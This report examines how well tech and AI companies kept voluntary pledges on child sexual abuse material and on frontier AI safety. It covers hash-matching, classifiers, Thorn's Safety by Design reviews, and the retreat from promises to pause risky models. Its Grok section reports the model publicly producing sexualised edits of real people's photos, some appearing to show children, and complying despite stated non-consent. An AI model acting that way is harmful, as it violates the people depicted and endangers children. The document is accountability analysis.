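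Some members may be looking for grooming in other ways. In 2025, 34 members reported identifying suspicious behaviour by accounts or users, and 22 had technology designed for it. One was testing a tool that estimates the risk of abuse in a livestream from session data, such as attempts to hide the user's identity, rather than from the video. Methods like these can sometimes catch an offender before any image exists to put on a list.

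Companies could have adopted image classifiers sooner. Google began offering its classifier free to other companies and charities in September 2018, and in 2020 its partners used it to sort more than 2 billion images. But four years after the launch, fewer than half of the coalition's members had an image classifier. In 2023, 57% had some kind of classifier for new material. In the coalition's account of that year's survey, TikTok said it used Google's tool, while Snap was still "investigating the development of technology" to find new material. Both companies now have seats on the coalition's board.

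Matching was much more common than classifiers throughout this period, and in 2023, 89% of members matched images against a list. This suggests that a voluntary coalition can spread a cheap shared tool for a known harm more easily than a costly, error-prone tool for a new one. It is harder to tell which spread faster after its launch, because there are no surveys from PhotoDNA's early years. Image classifiers took seven years to reach 72% of members. PhotoDNA had been available for twelve years by the 2021 survey, when every member was using or installing image matching.

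The lesson has other limits. Matching video is cheap and deals with known material, but incompatible formats held it back for years. Google's classifier was free to license, so its price can't explain why companies were slow to use it. The cost of reviewing flags and the risk of wrongly accusing customers are more likely explanations. A coalition could reduce both by training reviewers together or publishing error rates for each classifier, but the Tech Coalition's annual reports don't include such rates.

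### The Christchurch video

The industry has a similar shared list for terrorist material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members share hashes of terrorist images, videos and text. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. The video was new, so Facebook could not use the list to detect it.

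*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gave Facebook's account of what followed. Nobody reported the video during the live broadcast, which had fewer than 200 views. The first user report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. By the time Facebook removed the video, it had about 4,000 views, and somebody had already posted a link to a copy on another site.

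Facebook's classifiers had missed the broadcast as well. Good Morning America reported that Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, explained that a classifier needs thousands of examples to learn from. Facebook had plenty of examples of nudity and terrorist propaganda, but live footage from a gunman's own camera was very rare. The same problem affects any classifier for a new kind of abuse, because the first cases appear before there are examples to train on.

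Once Facebook had hashed the video, matching worked fairly well. In the first 24 hours the company removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so were online for a time. These figures include only the copies that Facebook found. Some versions were harder to detect, and the company added audio matching to catch them.

Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video through GIFCT's database. Wright (2019) reports in *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content* that by September the attack accounted for more than 1,000 of the database's unique hashes. Because these were shared, other members did not have to find and confirm each version themselves.

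Even so, the video never completely disappeared. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes copies that were still on Facebook a year later, although the company had removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack. More than a third of the extremist content referred to New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs in 2024 still concerned Christchurch, according to RNZ (2025). A shared list can greatly reduce the circulation of a well-known video but is unlikely to end it.

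In response to the attack, GIFCT's founders announced in September 2019 that it would become an independent organisation with its own staff. GIFCT also developed a procedure for members to share hashes and information during an attack. GIFCT activated the current version, the Incident Response Framework, seven times in 2024, according to its *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025), and 14 times in 2025. The procedure helps other companies respond sooner once one company has discovered a video, but it still depends on someone noticing the video first.

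GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the database at about 2.4 million hashes, including roughly 123,500 that members added in 2025. The 2024 report counted 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. One item can have several hashes, so the difference between the two figures does not mean the database grew sixfold in a year.

GIFCT is stricter than the Tech Coalition in requiring members to publish regular transparency reports that include the number of removals. In 2025, three companies working with its staff published their first reports. Seven companies joined that year, including Anthropic, but X, one of the four founders, left. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its own trust and safety work.

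The Christchurch video was in some ways easy to catch with a shared list. The gunman wanted an audience, the police contacted Facebook, and within hours every large platform knew what to look for. People who make abuse material usually try to keep it hidden, so a new video may circulate for a long time before anyone who could add it to a list sees it.

### AI-generated material

AI image generators make this problem worse because they can produce any number of new images, none of which is on a list at first. NCMEC received 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is a very misleading guide to how much material AI users are making.

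NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the 2025 reports into several groups. The figures in the table are rounded down, so they do not add up to 1.5 million.

| What the report concerned | Number of reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's checks of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
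| Users trying to alter or engage with a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through a chatbot | 3,000 |
| An unclear link to AI | 133,000 |

About 182,000 reports, or 12% of the total, therefore concerned users who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. Even if all 67,000 reports in 2024 had been of this kind, the number would have nearly tripled in a year. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the problem is clearly large even without Amazon's 1.1 million reports.

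For months the public could not tell reports of AI-generated images from reports of known material found in training data. In July 2025 The New York Times reported, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet", that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that Amazon's reports all came from scanning training data for known material. Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of them concerned AI-generated images. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons.

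Amazon's reports also show that hash-matching can produce many false alarms. The company said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which gave "a high percentage of false positives". Such a threshold is defensible for filtering training data, where losing an innocent picture does little harm, but it's a poor way to decide what to send to investigators. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough information for anyone to act on.

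Other AI companies also sent reports of little use. NCMEC named 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of those reports, gave too little information to locate the offence. Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI were among them. So was Wizz, which had improved its reporting with the coalition's help so that it could join. NCMEC said that Amazon's AI division and xAI had improved significantly by early 2026.

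The coalition's members responded by developing one template for reporting AI-generated material, with space for the prompts and the resulting images, and another for material that a company's own testers produce while checking a model. A third, for material in training data, was planned for 2026. Coalitions do this kind of work well because companies can agree on a form without exposing their products or accusing anyone.

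Companies are much worse at identifying AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled about 11,000, although the reporting form had given them that option since October 2023. The labels matter because police need to know whether an image shows a real child who may be in danger. The 158,000 files equal less than 0.3% of the images and videos companies reported in 2025 alone, but some AI images look so realistic that NCMEC's staff may have missed them.

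The IWF's own analysts search for abuse material, so its figures do not depend on how companies fill in a form. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF cautions that such totals depend partly on where its analysts look, and notes that several open-source video models came out in 2025. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that AI-generated videos made up only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed that year. But 65% of the AI-generated videos were in the most severe category, compared with 43% of other videos.

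The increase continued in the first half of 2026, when the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images, about 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That comparison uses a 2025 total of 4,512. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586, which would make the increase about 38%. The 2026 figure covers only still images, so it does not show whether the even steeper rise in videos has continued.

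The IWF adds realistic AI-generated images to its hash list once it has confirmed them, and companies can then block copies as they do with photographs. Matching can also stop a user who uploads a listed photograph to an AI tool to alter it. Neither measure prevents someone from generating a new image from a text prompt. A company that runs an image generator can check prompts and results with classifiers. Once it releases a model for people to run on their own computers, however, it can no longer see what they make, so most of the protection for those models has to come before release.

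## Have AI companies kept their child safety pledge?

In the April 2024 Safety by Design pledge, AI companies promised to build in this kind of protection. It is the AI pledge most directly comparable to the older coalitions' promises, because it concerns the same crime and many of the same companies signed it. The smaller signatories seem to have kept it in part. Outsiders cannot tell whether most of the larger ones have, because none of them accepted a published analysis of what they had left undone.

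### What the companies promised

The pledge has three principles, "develop", "deploy" and "maintain", each with three promises. Under "develop", companies promise to keep abuse material out of training data, stress-test models for their ability to produce it, and mark generated images and videos so that others can recognise them. Under "deploy", they promise to combat abuse in their products, assess models before hosting them, and give other developers information about child safety. Under "maintain", they promise to remove harmful models and "nudify" services from their platforms and search results, invest in research, and keep fighting abuse material on their platforms.

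Some of the wording is firm, such as the promise to "detect and remove" abuse material from training data and report any that is confirmed. Other promises require very little. A company need only "endeavor" to provide information about its models, and one suggested way to deal with people who evade AI markings is "considering" a watermark. None of the nine promises has a deadline.

According to Thorn, ten companies, including Amazon, agreed to these principles in April 2024. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July, bringing the total to 11.

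All 11 also agreed to report regularly on their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report quarterly, according to Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed. The other eight, including all the largest, chose annual reports. Thorn published the first of these in October 2025, so the public waited 18 months after the April 2024 pledge to read what Google or OpenAI had done about it.

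The duty to report has since become looser. Every signatory had originally agreed to report, but Thorn (2025) announced a move to annual reports for all companies "who choose to participate". In May 2026, Thorn's list of reports still had nothing on the second year. That was not yet late, since the first annual report came out six months after the period it covered, but no second report seems to have appeared by early December either.

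### Thorn's report on the first year

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers the year to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, point to reports they had already published, or do both. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI pointed to their own reports. The paper also has entries for Anthropic and Google under the individual promises, but it only links to the other three companies' reports. Readers have to search those reports for answers, and a report written for another purpose may not cover all nine promises.

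Thorn did not confirm, investigate or audit any of the information, so the only evidence is what the companies reported, although the survey covered the same promises for every company.

Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn compare their actions with their promises. Four agreed, and Thorn found a total of 26 gaps.

| Company | Promises analysed | Gaps | Examples of what was missing |
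|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 7 of 9 | 9 | Checks for abuse material in its models' output; measures to stop customers from training its models to produce it |
| Civitai | 9 of 9 | 8 | Matching against outside lists of known material; tests of new models before hosting them |
| Invoke | 9 of 9 | 6 | Detection of known material that users upload |
| Metaphysic | 9 of 9 | 3 | Regular red-teaming |

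These counts should not be used to rank the companies. Metaphysic makes video for film studios and lets nobody outside the company use its models, so it has less to protect against than Civitai, where anyone can share a model. More importantly, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described their measures without analyzing the gaps, so no gaps are listed for them. Companies that accepted more scrutiny look worse than those that avoided it, and so have a reason to refuse it next time.

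Civitai's quarterly reports show how its safeguards changed over time. In July 2024 Thorn said Civitai still needed to match files against verified lists, assess models before hosting them and add child safety information to its model pages. In October Civitai reported no progress, citing other priorities. By January 2025 it was scanning images users generated on its site and had banned nudify tools. But according to the annual report, all three measures were still missing. Civitai was by then seeking a licence for PhotoDNA, which other companies had been using for 15 years.

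Regular reporting revealed this delay but did not end it. Pressure from payment companies worked faster, and in May 2025 it led Civitai to ban models that imitate real people.

The figures also needed checking, because two of Civitai's conflict. In October 2024 the company reported that it had prevented more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing abuse material, but the annual report gives 380 for the whole period since April 2024. A running total cannot fall, so Civitai must have changed its definition or got one of the numbers wrong. Thorn published both figures without explaining the difference.

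Invoke reported detecting 3,302 abusive prompts and sending the same number of reports to NCMEC. Its filter errs on the side of false alarms, and NCMEC later named Invoke among the companies whose reports usually lacked the information needed to locate an offence. Invoke could have kept its promise to report abuse in a more useful way by sending fewer, better reports.

In a web summary, *Safety by Design* (2025), Thorn celebrated hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts, hundreds of removed models and "millions" of warnings to users. The full report suggests that much of this came from Civitai, which counted 338,292 abusive prompts, removed 258 models optimised for abuse material and showed 1,691,460 warnings. Thorn concluded from such results that Safety by Design "is effective". The results show that Civitai's filters caught a lot, but a site whose users attempted more abuse would also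 block more attempts. Civitai also put the accuracy of its own tools for checking generated images at only 75% to 80%.

### Cleaning the training data

The promise about training data followed an alarming discovery about LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to captioned images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published his study of it in December 2023. Developers had used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

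Thiel could not lawfully look through the images for abuse, so he used the dataset's safety scores to pick out links likely to lead to sexual content and sent them to PhotoDNA for matching. He also searched for entries that resembled the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

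That is fewer than one link in a million, though probably an undercount, because PhotoDNA recognises only known material and many of the links were dead. Thiel cautioned that so few images might not greatly change what a model can do. A model trained on images of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine the two. The pledge therefore also covers the risk of training image, video and audio models on both.

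LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a version with 2,236 links removed. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original version.

Three companies' answers to Thorn on this promise differ a good deal.

| Company | What it reported | What it left out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Used hash-matching and classifiers; in 2025 found CSAM in datasets before training and reported it to NCMEC | How many files it found | Kept, by its own account |
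| Anthropic | Was still setting up hash-matching and a way to report matches; had begun filtering adult content from images collected from the web | When it would finish | Partly kept |
| Mistral AI | Used its own classifiers to remove all nudity; excluded certain websites | How well the classifiers work | Impossible to tell |

Google's answer is the most convincing because the company found abuse material and reported it, which shows that it was looking. If a company reports finding none, its data may be clean or its scanner may have missed the material.

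A year after promising to detect and remove CSAM from its training data, Anthropic was unusually frank in admitting that it had not finished. It released no models that could produce images, video or audio that year, which reduced the danger. But the promise applies to all training data, and hash-matching was an old and widely available technology. Anthropic may well have completed the work since.

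Mistral told Thorn that it had audited 100% of its datasets. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this figure refers to filtering for adult content in general, which can miss abuse material because some of it contains no nudity. Removing all nudity should still make it harder for a model to learn to combine children with sexual content. Thorn published no gap analysis for Mistral on this promise, so there is no outside opinion on whether the filter is good enough.

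The other large companies' answers are harder to judge. OpenAI said only that it "takes steps" to remove CSAM and other harmful content. Meta said it filters its data, except for datasets that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms that appear to screen for CSAM themselves. One of its criteria is whether a platform publicly says it screens, so for data from those platforms, Meta's promise partly depends on another company's unaudited claim.

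Amazon, which gave Thorn only a link, scanned its training data on a huge scale in 2025, but its reports to NCMEC were no use to investigators. It seems to have kept its pledge on detection much better than on reporting.

### The shortfalls that Thorn listed

Thorn lists successes in its web summary, but also reports that the marking of AI-generated content was "nearly zero" across open-source releases. A mark can be information attached to a file, which people can easily remove, or a watermark hidden in the image itself. Google requires its own products that generate images, video or audio to use a robust mark, such as its SynthID watermark. A company that lets people download a model has much less control, because users can change the software that adds the mark.

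None of the four companies that accepted the gap analysis had assessed and improved its marking with deliberate misuse in mind, although the pledge specifically mentions it. Marks are of little use to the police unless they survive in the files that offenders share.

Thorn also found that companies did not consistently give openly released models the same protections as their closed ones. Sites that host models did not consistently test uploads, and search engines did not consistently remove links to nudify tools. Thorn saw no meaningful measures to stop people from using AI agents to automate sexual extortion or coding models to build nudify services. The pledge dates from before such agents were common, so a company could follow much of its text and still not guard against these uses.

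Thorn has a commercial interest in some of its advice. It recommends that developers use specialised tools to detect CSAM, and it sells such tools to the industry under the name Safer. The product's home page, Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection*, shows the logo of Stability AI, a signatory, under the words "Trusted by". OpenAI uses Thorn's hash library and classifier, and Mistral is a former customer.

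The advice may still be right, since general nudity filters do miss some abuse material. Thorn's expertise is also a good reason to involve it. But Thorn does not claim to be the signatories' auditor, and it would be badly placed to act as one because it recruits them, sells to some of them and depends on their cooperation for its reports.

### Why testing a model can be a crime

The signatories promised to stress-test their models only "within the bounds of law". US federal law prohibits making and possessing CSAM, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and has no general exemption for safety testing. A tester who asks an image generator for such a picture, hoping it will refuse, could be attempting a crime. If the model produces the picture, the tester may possess illegal material.

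Prosecutors might never charge a tester who acted in good faith, but a company's lawyers cannot count on that. Meta told Thorn that the law limits what it can test for, and that it believes its testing is "highly effective". Both statements may be true, but the legal limits also make it hard to check how effective the testing is.

Companies can still do a good deal of testing within the law. Google reported writing more than 19,000 prompts for child safety tests and evaluating over 700,000 responses in 2024, across text, images, video and audio. It tested only "to the extent legally permissible", and it did not publish how often its models failed. Anthropic said it had tested every model it deployed, but its models did not generate images, so it avoided the hardest legal problem, which is that a test could itself produce an illegal picture. Developers of image generators can check whether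 a model will produce adult sexual content and, separately, how it depicts children. Together the results give some indication of the risk without anyone trying to make an illegal picture.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to legally test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The IWF supported the change. The amendment would allow proper tests by people outside the companies, but it would not give legal protection to testers working in California.

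In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would give developers limited protection from liability when they screen training data for abuse material. This would help them keep their promise about training data rather than the one about testing. In October 2025, Thorn was still calling for partnerships between government and industry that would make testing lawful. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* of April 2026 urged states to update their child exploitation laws for AI "while encouraging rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers".

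The law therefore excuses some gaps in testing, but not a company's failure to match uploads against a list or to check what its model produces for customers.

### Grok and the companies outside the pledge

The biggest public scandal over this kind of harm involved Grok's developer, xAI, which is not one of the pledge's 11 signatories. xAI did sign the Seoul commitments a month after the pledge began.

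In late December 2025, many X users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to show the person in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Most of the targets were women, but some were children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI tool to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. From that sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and estimated that there were 1.8 million among 4.4 million images posted in nine days.

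The figure for children is less certain than the overall total. It is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make the true number a fifth higher or lower. Judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It could not see users' requests, so it did not know how many pictures began as photographs of real people. The group is also a long-standing critic of X, which once sued it. Even so, the episode would look like a few isolated errors only if the true figure were far lower than the estimate.

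Many of these images would not meet the legal definition of CSAM. In January Elon Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, which is consistent with an estimate that includes children in swimwear. But the IWF reported that its analysts had found criminal images on a dark web forum of girls who appeared to be between 11 and 13, and that users there said they had made the images with Grok.

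Governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under Britain's Online Safety Act on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a wider criminal investigation. Oregon and Virginia did not sue until November.

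Reuters tested the limits X had put on Grok in mid-January. Its reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, all adults, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with most requests, sometimes after reporters had said the person did not consent. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the Safety by Design pledge, so this is a rare comparison between signatories and a company that hadn't signed. It is only weak evidence that the pledge led the signatories to refuse, because the pictures showed adults and the three companies had good commercial reasons to refuse anyway. Companies that were already more careful were probably also more willing to sign, and the same selection effect makes the Tech Coalition's members hard to judge.

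The episode also showed that the pledge does not bind companies that haven't signed it, even when signatories depend on them. Better reporting by signatories cannot change that. Mistral, for example, gets its image generation from Black Forest Labs, which is not on Thorn's list of signatories. Portnoff and Simpson found that Mistral had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to stop its models from producing abuse material.

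### OpenAI's free classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that can find new abuse material and indicate whether it may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier. Organisations approved by OpenAI can use it for free.

OpenAI estimated from images uploaded by its own users that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to 19%. The cost of reviewing false alarms is probably one reason companies have been slow to adopt classifiers.

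Early users reported their own results. Reviewers at fal, which runs AI image and video models for other companies, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video company, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These numbers are encouraging, but they cover only the images the classifier flagged, so they don't measure how much it missed.

Alongside the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, calls it the first for a CSAM classifier in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). According to ROOST, the card breaks down performance by age, race and sex, and reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video. ROOST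 was a partner in the launch and works with OpenAI on other projects, so its praise deserves some caution, but publishing the classifier's weaknesses gives others specific claims to check.

To be approved for the classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides both, though an organisation still has to pay reviewers.

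In the model card, OpenAI also called for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection systems. Portnoff, who wrote Thorn's progress reports, is leading ROOST's new research into how accurate these tools are. Independent results would help fill the largest gap in the evidence on the pledge, which is that a company like Mistral can say it uses classifiers without revealing how well they work.

At the same time, OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. The company removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and points the user towards specialist help. If the user keeps trying, it can close the account or report them to the authorities. The experts OpenAI consulted included Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, who had led an evaluation of similar warnings on Pornhub's British site. Most people who saw a warning there did not search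 for such material again in the same session, though they may have looked elsewhere.

These measures fit the promise to invest in research and new technology, but OpenAI may have introduced them for other reasons, including regulators' attention to AI companies after the Grok scandal. The classifier is still the strongest evidence that a signatory has done something costly that also helps its competitors.

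OpenAI also said in its announcement that it had begun taking part in Lantern, the Tech Coalition's signal-sharing programme. But in Thorn's report, published 13 months earlier, OpenAI had already listed joining Lantern among the steps it had taken to keep the pledge. It may have joined long before it was ready to exchange signals.

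## What AI companies did with their frontier safety pledges

Unlike the Safety by Design pledge, the frontier safety pledges deal with severe harms that mostly have not happened yet, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, but several have since weakened its most important promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe.

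### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. According to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers without a safety framework would publish one before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The law firm Freshfields said each framework had to set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable" unless it took precautions, and how it would stay below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments.

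The British government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others signed later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute put the total at 20 signatories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve companies had a published framework at the end of 2025, and the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 gave the same number.

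| When the framework appeared | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| After Seoul, by February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| Not among the twelve | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The pledge required little new from the three companies in the first row, since Google had published its framework four days before the Seoul summit and the other two had published theirs in 2023. It seems to have had more effect on the second group. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published in the week or so before the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. The Safety by Design pledge had no deadlines and led to no similar cluster of publications.

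xAI put out its draft on the day the summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, and it did not explain how xAI would choose its safeguards. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that date as well, and released the final framework on 20 August.

Two of the eight companies in the last row have clearly broken the promise to publish. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine leading developers, found that neither had a framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The case against the others is weaker. IBM and Samsung mostly build smaller models, so they could argue that a pledge about frontier models does not yet apply to them, though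 it would then be odd that they signed it.

The institute's reviewers found that the published frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds. A company might promise, for example, to act once a model gives "significant" help to someone making a weapon. Two honest people could disagree about whether the same test results meet that threshold, and the company makes the final decision.

### How the promises to pause changed

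Four of the largest developers once said fairly plainly that they would hold back a model they could not make safe. The table compares those statements with their later ones.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind | February 2026: to consider a delay if it is ahead of its rivals and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
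| OpenAI | December 2023: to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower | April 2025: to require sufficient safeguards, but perhaps relax the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: to put a model on hold, or take other precautions, if it reached a warning level before safeguards were ready | February 2025: the same kind of precautions, but adopting them may depend on whether other developers do so too |
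| Meta | February 2025: to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk and not to release one that posed a "high" risk | 2026: weaker, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers |

Anthropic weakened its pledge in steps. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and make the case for regulation to the US government. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. In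 the same version, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, some with outside review, and separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for its 2025 clause but attached conditions. Before relaxing a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders could check for the public acknowledgement but would mostly have to trust OpenAI on the other conditions.

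Google argued that some precautions do society little good unless every developer takes them. Excellent security at Google, for example, would not help much if thieves could steal an equally capable model from another company. Google's original promise was also weaker than it looks, because it always allowed other precautions instead of a pause.

Meta's case is the hardest to judge, because the reviewers who say it "backslided" on pausing do not identify the clause or give Meta's reason in their published comments. Even the 2025 version took competitors into account. It counted a risk as "critical" only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a dangerous one already on the market might not qualify.

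OpenAI's change has already affected a decision about one of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, said that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. By late September, OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what it described as stronger safeguards.

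Under the 2023 rules, those safeguards would have had to reduce the risk to "medium" before release, and OpenAI might have been able to show that they did. But the revised framework no longer includes a score for the risk that remains after safeguards. It requires only that the safeguards be sufficient, and OpenAI decides whether they are.

### Revising a promise and breaking it

A company that rewrites its framework in public has a decent defence. All the companies said in their frameworks from the start that they would revise them, and in 2023 they were largely guessing which capabilities would matter and how to test for them. Without corrections, the policies would soon have been bad ones. A company that announces it has withdrawn a promise has also misled people less than one that leaves the promise on its website and quietly ignores it.

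The argument about competitors is also a serious one, because a pause by only the most careful developer may well leave everybody less safe. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic already had several strong competitors and made the promise anyway. A promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them from some of its own employees with access to sensitive systems. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before it took effect. Anthropic may have been right that the old standard was unrealistic, but when a company makes a change this late, outsiders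 cannot easily tell whether it is correcting an unrealistic standard or weakening one it was about to miss.

A company can also follow its revised framework and still break the Seoul pledge. The pledge to hold back a model that exceeds the company's risk thresholds has no exception for what competitors do. If Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI exceeded its own threshold because a rival had done so, it would break its promise to the governments that hosted the summit. It could avoid this by raising the threshold first, since the pledge lets each company set its own.

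The promises to pause don't fit neatly under "kept", "partly kept", "broken" or "impossible to tell". For Anthropic's, "withdrawn" is more accurate. The company did not clearly violate the promise while it was in force, but it gets little credit for keeping a promise to stop if it withdrew the promise before having to stop. OpenAI and Google still have theirs, but in a weaker, conditional form.

The AI companies made a few unusually clear promises, so outsiders can see exactly what they took back. The child safety coalitions' record is almost the reverse, since the Tech Coalition mostly made vague promises and then reported vague progress.

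### What the July 2026 index adds

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent attempt to judge these companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six categories, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, and five of the nine answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the survey | Has a framework |
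|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | No |

The reviewers described the changes to the pause promises as a "moving goalpost" ("moving the goalposts" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still came first overall and had the best grade for its framework, a B−. These judgments are compatible because a detailed policy with a weakened promise can still be better than a thin one.

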